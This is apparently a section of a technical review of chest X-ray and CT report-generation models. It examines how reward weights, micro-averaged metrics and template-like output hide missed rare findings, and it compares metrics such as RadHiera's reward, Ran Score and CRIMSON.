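Training for clinical scores does not necessarily change how template-like the text is. The two sample reports that Chen, Jin and colleagues print share five sentences, including "the lungs are clear" and "there is no focal consolidation". One adds that the lungs are overinflated and the other that the heart is enlarged. Both additions are correct, but the first report omits the signs of emphysema that the radiologist described, and the second omits a curved spine and an old collarbone deformity. Both reports resemble a normal template with one or two sentences changed, much like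 the output of *Replace and Report*. Two examples are weak evidence about the whole test set, and the clinical scores do not show how often the model omits rarer findings because they are all micro-averaged.

*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) weights its reward by disease severity. The system writes both findings and impression. For each disease c, the reward for the impression is +w_c for a correct mention, −w_c for a miss or a false alarm, and zero for a correct negative. The weight w_c is larger for critical conditions such as pneumothorax and pulmonary oedema, so missing one of these is penalised more than missing a minor disease.

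However, the weights do not make the model more willing to report a critical disease when in doubt. Let q again be the probability that the patient has it. Mentioning the disease earns q × w_c − (1 − q) × w_c on average, and leaving it out earns −q × w_c. Mentioning it is better when

2q − 1 > −q, that is, q > 1/3.

The weight applies equally to misses and false alarms, so it cancels out, and the threshold for reporting a finding is one third for both a pneumothorax and the most trivial finding. This is lower than the threshold of one half under label accuracy, so the reward encourages the model to report more. The larger weight only makes a critical disease count for more when the system compares the reports in a group. To lower the threshold for critical diseases, the penalty for a miss would have to exceed the penalty for a false alarm. If the miss penalty were three times as large, the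 threshold would be one fifth.

RadHiera has another reward for consistency between the findings and the impression. An impression scores 1 if every disease in it also appears in the findings, and 0 otherwise. A normal impression, like those a normal template produces, names no diseases, so it always scores 1, even when the findings describe a large pneumothorax. The severity reward does penalise this omission if the reference impression names the disease.

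In Du and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-CXR, neither addition improved label F1 by itself:

| Rewards | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.332 | 0.747 |
| Base reward for wording and clinical content | 0.368 | 0.772 |
| Base and consistency | 0.368 | 0.789 |
| Base and severity | 0.359 | 0.821 |
| All three | 0.394 | 0.851 |

The consistency score uses the same rule as the consistency reward, so it also rises when impressions name fewer diseases. The full system also had a higher F1, which suggests that naming fewer diseases was not the main reason consistency improved. Surprisingly, the severity reward raised consistency more than the consistency reward did. Du and colleagues do not report recall for individual critical conditions such as pneumothorax or oedema, so their results do not show whether the extra weight reduced the misses it was meant to prevent.

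## Results on abnormal studies and rare findings

The average scores for RadHiera don't show whether it misses fewer pneumothoraces, and the same is true of most of the other training experiments. An average can hide such failures because normal studies, which a template describes well, can raise the score of a system that does badly on sick patients. Among sick patients, a few common findings can also outweigh many rare ones in the average.

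### Normal and abnormal studies in the ReXrank Challenge

The largest comparison that separates normal from abnormal studies is the ReXrank Challenge V1.0, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, report results for 24 models, eight of them new submissions and 16 from an earlier leaderboard. The models generated findings sections for four datasets. The main dataset, ReXGradient, is private and holds 10,000 studies from 67 medical institutions in the United States. The others are the official MIMIC-CXR test set (2,347 studies), 590 IU X-ray studies and 62 studies from CheXpert Plus.

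The challenge used eight metrics. Six have appeared in earlier experiments: BLEU-2, BERTScore, the similarity of CheXbert representations, RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ and GREEN. The other two are RaTEScore, which compares medical terms and allows for synonyms, and FineRadScore, in which a language model corrects a report line by line and rates how serious each correction is.

The table shows the share of ReXGradient reports with no significant error. For abnormal studies, it also shows the share with no actionable error, which is a stricter standard. A dash means that the paper's text does not give the value.

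| Model | Normal, no significant error | Abnormal, no significant error | Abnormal, no actionable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 89.0% | 43.3% | 11.7% |
| CXRMate-ED | – | 43.1% | 13.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 92.0% | 42.0% | 10.8% |
| MoERad-IU | 90.2% | 38.1% | – |

Zhang, Acosta and colleagues summarise this as less than 45% "error-free reporting" on abnormal cases, a figure that allows errors rated less than significant. By the stricter standard, the best of these models got only about one abnormal study in eight right. The challenge produced 240,000 reports on this dataset, so the judgements presumably came from a language model, and the exact rates depend on how reliable that model is.

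The challenge had no normal template among its entries, which makes both columns of significant errors harder to interpret. A template would make almost no errors on normal studies, whereas MAIRA-2, at 92%, made a significant error in about 8% of them. On abnormal studies, a template would also avoid significant errors whenever the only abnormality was minor, such as wear in the spine. Some of the 42% may be studies of this kind.

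The template could score higher than MAIRA-2 on a test set with many normal studies. If 70% of studies were normal, 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 42% = 77% of MAIRA-2's reports would have no significant error. If 30% were normal, the figure for the same model would be 57%. The template would match MAIRA-2 on the first test set if 23% of the abnormal studies had only insignificant findings, because 70% + 0.3 × 23% is also 77%. On the second, 39% of the abnormal studies would need to have only insignificant findings.

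MoERad-IU's results show how much a ranking can depend on normal studies. Over all 10,000 ReXGradient studies, it had the best score on four of the eight metrics: BLEU, RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ and RaTEScore. On the normal studies alone, its RadGraph-F1 was 0.367, the highest of any model. On the abnormal studies, the highest RadGraph-F1 was MedVersa's 0.169, and MoERad-IU ranked 13th by FineRadScore. A developer who saw only the overall BLEU and RadGraph-F1 would have chosen MoERad-IU over models that describe disease better.

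Rankings also changed between hospitals. MedVersa came first at several sites and between 17th and 20th at others. Sites may differ in their share of abnormal studies, but also in equipment and reporting style, so per-site rankings alone can't show why a model's position changed. The challenge did not consistently give the models earlier images, which probably hurt those designed to use them.

### Micro and macro averages for the same models

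Splitting the studies still leaves common and rare findings mixed together. *Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a metric that gives rare findings more influence. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the generated report and the reference and marks 21 labels as present or absent in each. Fourteen are the CheXpert categories, and the other seven include emphysema, calcification, cavities and cysts, and abnormalities of the windpipe and bronchi. The Ran Score is the macro F1 over all 21 labels.

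They applied it to seven generators on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR studies.

| Model | Accuracy (micro) | Micro F1 | Macro F1 (Ran Score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-RG4 | 0.854 | 0.498 | 0.333 |
| R2GenGPT | 0.877 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Libra | 0.861 | 0.454 | 0.285 |
| RGRG | 0.874 | 0.443 | 0.220 |
| PromptMRG | 0.881 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| MedKit | 0.868 | 0.382 | 0.164 |
| XrayGPT | 0.839 | 0.127 | 0.045 |

Macro F1 is lower than micro F1 for every model, but the proportional drop varies. LLM-RG4 leads R2GenGPT by 8% on micro F1 and by 35% on macro F1, and Libra overtakes R2GenGPT on macro F1. Both models therefore gain more from the less common labels than R2GenGPT does. It is unclear whether LLM-RG4 finds more of them or raises fewer false alarms, because the precision and recall values in the paper's text are swapped in its table. The swap does not affect F1.

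Accuracy again provides very little information. PromptMRG has the highest accuracy but only the fifth-best F1, and XrayGPT is within 0.015 of LLM-RG4 on accuracy with about a quarter of its micro F1. On micro F1, XrayGPT may not even beat a normal template. "No Finding" is true of 33% of reports, so a template credited only for that label would have a micro F1 of 0.66/(1 + R), where R is the average number of positive labels in a reference. The template would match XrayGPT's 0.127 if R were 4.2 and beat it if R were lower. XrayGPT is slightly ahead on macro F1, where the template would score about 0.024.

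A metric can count a rare finding only if its labeller recognises it. In 300 MIMIC-CXR reports labelled by six radiologists, Qwen3-14B with its original instructions found 29% of the pneumothoraces and half of the fractures. After Zhang, Lin and colleagues added examples and synonyms to the instructions, it found all of them, and macro F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.956. The published rates imply that the 300 reports contained only seven pneumothoraces and four fractures. Because the researchers refined the instructions on the same reports, the perfect scores may not hold on other reports. Even so, the results show that an earlier version of the metric would have missed most correctly reported pneumothoraces.

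### Recall finding by finding

A macro average still combines findings that a system detects well with findings it hardly detects. *PriorRG* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for each finding separately. Its system receives the new X-ray, the most recent earlier one, the reason for the examination and the patient's history. The paper compares it with SEI, an older system that receives the reason for the examination but no earlier X-ray. The table includes the six rarest findings and four common ones. "Share" is the percentage of all positive labels in the MIMIC-CXR test set that belong to the finding.

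| Finding | Share of positive labels | Recall, SEI | Recall, PriorRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 14.8% | 0.633 | 0.687 |
| Lung opacity | 13.8% | 0.170 | 0.338 |
| Support devices | 12.8% | 0.708 | 0.755 |
| Pleural effusion | 12.4% | 0.697 | 0.630 |
| Pneumonia | 4.4% | 0.065 | 0.214 |
| Consolidation | 3.3% | 0.194 | 0.171 |
| Lung lesion | 2.5% | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Fracture | 1.8% | 0.000 | 0.043 |
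| Other pleural abnormality | 1.6% | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.0% | 0.039 | 0.320 |

PriorRG's mean recall is 0.15 for the six rarest findings and 0.53 for the seven most common, compared with 0.06 and 0.45 for SEI. Frequency only partly explains these differences. Both systems miss most lung opacities, which are common, and PriorRG does fairly well on pneumothorax, the rarest finding. The stated reason for the examination may help with pneumothorax, because a doctor who orders a follow-up X-ray often names it in the request.

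A micro average can stay almost the same even if a model stops reporting rare findings. Based on these figures, if PriorRG stopped mentioning the six rarest findings, including pneumonia and pneumothorax, it would lose some correct labels but also avoid many false alarms. Its micro F1 would fall from 0.511 to about 0.508, a difference that most papers in this field would treat as a tie, while its macro F1 would fall from 0.376 to about 0.298.

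Both systems still write normal reports far too often for patients with abnormal findings. SEI's reports get the "No Finding" label 3.7 times as often as the references do, and PriorRG's get it 2.2 times as often. When a generated report names no disease, the reference has some finding in 84% of cases for SEI and 74% for PriorRG.

### MIMIC-ABN: scoring only the abnormal sentences

Developers can also remove the normal text before scoring. Ni and colleagues did this when they compared training on complete reports with training on abnormal sentences. They trained a classifier on labelled IU X-ray sentences (where its F1 was 98.3 out of 100) and used it to pick out the abnormal sentences in MIMIC-CXR. Later papers call this dataset MIMIC-ABN.

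On these sentences, the paper's own retrieval system had an average recall of 0.224, compared with 0.157 for the network trained to generate them. The retrieval system matches regions of the X-ray with 1,306 groups of similar abnormal sentences and returns the three best matches. A radiologist who rated the output for 20 X-rays scored the two systems closer together, giving retrieval 6.35 out of 10 and the network 6.15. The sentences from the real reports scored only 7.85. The radiologist found that the retrieved sentences covered more abnormalities but sometimes included false ones, as copied text did in other experiments.

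Liu, Ma and colleagues tested PriorRG on both versions of the data. F1 here is the micro average over the 14 CheXpert categories.

| System | Dataset | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEI | MIMIC-CXR | 0.382 | 0.135 | 0.299 | 0.410 | 0.460 |
| SEI | MIMIC-ABN | 0.267 | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.408 | 0.435 |
| PriorRG | MIMIC-CXR | 0.412 | 0.175 | 0.324 | 0.485 | 0.511 |
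| PriorRG | MIMIC-ABN | 0.326 | 0.102 | 0.242 | 0.476 | 0.471 |
| CMN | MIMIC-ABN | 0.256 | 0.066 | 0.230 | 0.454 | 0.460 |

PriorRG's BLEU-4 is 42% lower on MIMIC-ABN, but its F1 is only 8% lower. For SEI, the drops are 46% and 5%. Some of the BLEU-4 drop comes from losing credit for stock normal sentences and some from the more varied wording of abnormal ones, but we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes. Liu, Ma and colleagues also trained PriorRG further on MIMIC-ABN before testing it there, so its two sets of scores don't come from one fixed model. The MIMIC-ABN test set has only 378 reports, so the 0.011 lead over CMN on F1 could easily be due to chance.

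In another of their experiments, word overlap rose far more than disease-label scores. When they removed the clinical context and the earlier image from the report-writing stage, BLEU-4 was 0.102 and F1 was 0.496. With both included, BLEU-4 was 72% higher, at 0.175, and F1 was 3% higher, at 0.511. A request that mentions a new feeding tube, for example, helps the system predict that the report will open by describing the tube's course. This makes the report more useful to the doctor who asked about the tube, but it is little evidence that the system can detect an unexpected fracture.

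### Template collapse in chest CT

The most explicit measurement of template-like output comes from chest CT scans. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, use "template collapse" to describe models that write fluent but repetitive reports and leave out the patient's own findings. Their results can't be used as estimates for chest X-ray systems because CT is harder for these models. A CT scan has millions of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), an abnormality may occupy very few of them, and the datasets are smaller.

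One study tested four published models on CT-RATE, a collection of 25,678 chest CT studies with labels for 18 findings. It measured recall (termed "survival" in the paper) for each finding, then averaged it separately over the rarest and most common quarters of findings. Even the rarest findings were fairly common. In a subset of 1,564 scans, the six rarest each occurred in 7% to 11% of cases, more often than fractures in MIMIC-CXR.

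Their measure of variety is the effective vocabulary. It starts from the entropy of the phrases in all of a model's reports,

H = − Σ p log₂ p, effective vocabulary = 2^H,

where p is the share of each phrase. Four phrases used equally often have an entropy of 2 and an effective vocabulary of 4. If one of them makes up 85% of the text and the others 5% each, the effective vocabulary is only 1.8, although the number of different phrases is still four. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues calculate it for single words and for pairs of words.

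The last measure, normal bias similarity, uses a text encoder to turn every report into a vector. It averages the vectors of real reports from scans without any of the 18 findings, then computes the cosine similarity between this average and each generated report's vector. A model that varies its wording but always describes a healthy chest would have both a large vocabulary and a high similarity.

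| Source of the report | BLEU | Macro F1 | Recall, rarest quarter | Recall, commonest quarter | Effective word pairs | Similarity to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | – | – | 1.000 | 0.999 | 2,402 | – |
| CT-CHAT | 0.277 | 0.189 | 0.035 | 0.207 | 392 | 0.877 |
| HULU-Med | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.300 | 1,393 | 0.845 |
| Reg2RG | 0.275 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 528 | 0.923 |
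| SAMF | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.187 | 271 | 0.918 |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.622 | 1,826 | 0.730 |

CT-CHAT had the best BLEU score but found 3.5% of the rarest findings. Fluid around the heart was present in 112 of the 1,564 scans, and CT-CHAT correctly mentioned it in one. SAMF and Reg2RG never did. CT-CHAT wrote the same normal report, word for word, for 452 scans, or 28.9% of the subset. SAMF's most common normal report covered 20.8%, and six reports made up 80% of its output. The radiologists' most common report covered 0.8%. Some of the scans that received repeated reports may have been normal, so those reports were not necessarily all wrong.

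However, models that rarely repeat themselves can also miss rare findings. HULU-Med and Reg2RG both missed over 90% of the rarest findings, although 99.2% and 95.3% of their reports, respectively, were unique. Counting duplicates would have detected the problem in CT-CHAT and SAMF but not in these two models. Reg2RG's reports had the highest similarity to normal reports, which helps explain its low recall despite its varied text. The similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own, though, because Maye-Lasserre and colleagues give none for the radiologists' reports, many of which also consist mostly of normal statements.

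### Detecting first and writing afterwards

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues propose CLarGen, in the last row of the table, as a remedy. Like LaB-RAG for X-rays, it predicts labels with a classifier, retrieves five reports based on those labels, and has a language model write the report from the labels and the retrieved reports. The classifier's training loss gives rare findings more weight, and the system chooses five reports that together cover the predicted findings.

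CLarGen raised recall on the rarest findings to 0.628, from 0.035 for CT-CHAT, but scored 25% lower on BLEU and 22% lower on ROUGE-L. A developer choosing between them on word overlap would have chosen CT-CHAT, which missed nearly all of the rarest findings. In a further test that separated the effects of labels and wording, the language model scored 0.002 on BLEU and 0.408 on F1 when it received only the predicted labels. When it received only the image features and learned to write reports from them, it scored 0.329 on BLEU, the highest in the study, and 0.294 on F1.

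The best evidence that the report writer causes much of the loss comes from changing the image encoder. With three encoders of increasing quality, a simple classifier's F1 rose from 0.385 to 0.464 and 0.512, and CLarGen's rose from 0.342 to 0.431 and 0.486. Models trained conventionally, to write the report directly from the image features, stayed between 0.184 and 0.193, so almost none of the extra information about disease in the better features reached their reports. Pino and colleagues had found a smaller loss of this kind in 2021, when their word-by-word decoder left out fractures that the image network could detect.

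CLarGen's higher recall comes with more false positives and lower word overlap. The reference reports contain an average of 3.43 positive findings per scan. The published rates imply the following averages for CLarGen and two models that write reports directly from the same image features.

| System | Correct findings per scan | Missed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLarGen | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
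| Image features to Qwen | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Image features to Llama | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

More than half of the findings that CLarGen reports are not in the reference. The language model repeated 84% of the classifier's false positives, so it does little to filter them. Compared with the Qwen version, CLarGen adds about 1.7 false findings for each extra correct one, while OraPO added more than three.

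CLarGen's labels also come from the same 18 categories that the metric scores, which favours it as CheXpert labels favoured CNN-TRG. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring the reports with three other language models instead of the original labeller. CLarGen's lead over CT-CHAT remained between 0.28 and 0.32, so it does not depend on one labeller. It could still depend on the choice of categories, since none of these scores covers findings outside the list.

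### Giving normal text no credit

A metric can also build the template into its scale. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, describe a metric in which a language model, GPT-5.2, extracts only the abnormal findings from both reports. Each finding f gets a weight w(f) that reflects its clinical importance:

- 1 if it is urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax
- 0.5 if it changes the patient's care but is not urgent, such as a moderate effusion
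- 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording
- 0 if it is expected or harmless, such as wear in an older patient's spine

The weight given to a finding can depend on the patient's age and the reason for the examination. For example, calcium in the aorta is given no weight in a 75-year-old but may be given some in a 25-year-old.

A correctly reported finding earns its weight w. If its details contain significant errors, such as the wrong side, it earns w × w/(w + E) instead, where E is 0.5 for each error. Let C be the total earned, F the total weight of false findings and W the total weight of the findings in the reference. When W is above zero, the score is

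(C − F)/W if C ≥ F, and −(F − C)/(1 + F − C) otherwise.

Suppose a reference report contains a tension pneumothorax (weight 1) and a moderate effusion (weight 0.5). A generated report that mentions both but puts the effusion on the wrong side scores (1 + 0.25)/1.5 = 0.83. One that mentions only the effusion scores 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. A normal template scores 0, however many of its normal sentences match the reference. A report that omits both findings and adds a false nodule scores −0.5/1.5 = −0.33. A score of 0 therefore means the report is no more useful than the template a radiologist could have started from, and a negative score means it is worse.

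A normal report gets a CRIMSON score of 1 when the reference has no finding with a weight above zero. This is sensible for a single patient, but it lets a normal template score above zero on average. The template's mean score equals the share of such references, which would be at least about 0.38 on IU X-ray and 0.11 on the official MIMIC-CXR test set if the dataset labels are right. A developer who wants zero to mean "no better than a template" has to report abnormal studies separately.

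The rule also has an unexpected effect on uncertain findings. Suppose a patient has at most one finding, of weight w, with probability q. Mentioning it earns 1 if it is present and −w/(1 + w) if it is absent, while a normal report earns 0 or 1. Mentioning it has the higher expected score when

q > (1 + 2w)/(2 + 3w).

The threshold is 55% for a finding that needs no action and 60% for an urgent one. Used as a reward, CRIMSON would therefore train a model to report urgent findings slightly less readily than non-urgent ones in such patients, even though it weights urgent findings more heavily. As with RadHiera, heavier weights alone do not make a model more likely to report a dangerous finding.

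Baharoon and colleagues used 30 constructed cases to test whether metrics rank reports the way three chest radiologists do. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10 and ROUGE-L 2. Of the three cases about normal findings, CheXbert ranked two correctly and the other older metrics none. However, the cases favour CRIMSON because they illustrate the principles it is based on.

CRIMSON's advantage was much smaller on the 50 studies with radiologists' error counts that Schwartz and colleagues also used. Kendall's τ with these counts ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and from 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN, and GREEN was slightly ahead in two of the four groups of candidate reports. When Baharoon and colleagues dropped GREEN's credit for matched findings and used only its error count, its range rose to 0.71–0.80. This supports their case against rewarding shared statements, although an error count has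 a natural advantage when the standard is also an error count.

### Missing pertinent negatives

Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings because radiologists differ in which ones they write down, and penalising those differences would add noise. But this also removes pertinent negatives, which answer the doctor's question.

In one of the PriorRG examples, the patient was examined because a Dobbhoff tube had recently been placed. This thin feeding tube can enter the airway by mistake and puncture the lung. The radiologist described the tube's position and added that there were no complications, "notably no pneumothorax". PriorRG's report included this statement, but SEI's did not. The difference matters to the doctor who placed the tube, because a report that doesn't mention pneumothorax could mean that the lung is intact or that nobody checked. CRIMSON neither rewards PriorRG for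 including the statement nor penalizes SEI for omitting it.

Under this formula, a report on a normal study scores 1 even if it contains only a single normal sentence, the same as a complete report. If the patient does have a pneumothorax, a report that says "no pneumothorax" loses as much as one that doesn't mention pneumothorax, although the false denial may stop the doctor from looking further. MIMIC-ABN has a similar limitation because its references contain no normal sentences. The Ran Score treats a denial and an omission alike because both leave the label absent.

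CRIMSON already receives the reason for the examination, so a revised version could list the negative findings relevant to the doctor's question and count each missing one as an omission. Radiologists would have to agree on that list, and their disagreements would bring back some of the noise that the rule avoids. The objection matters a good deal when the score is used to decide which reports a hospital can use. It also matters when the score serves as a reward, because a model trained on it would not be rewarded for answering the doctor's question when the answer is no. It matters less when a developer only wants to know whether a model detects disease.
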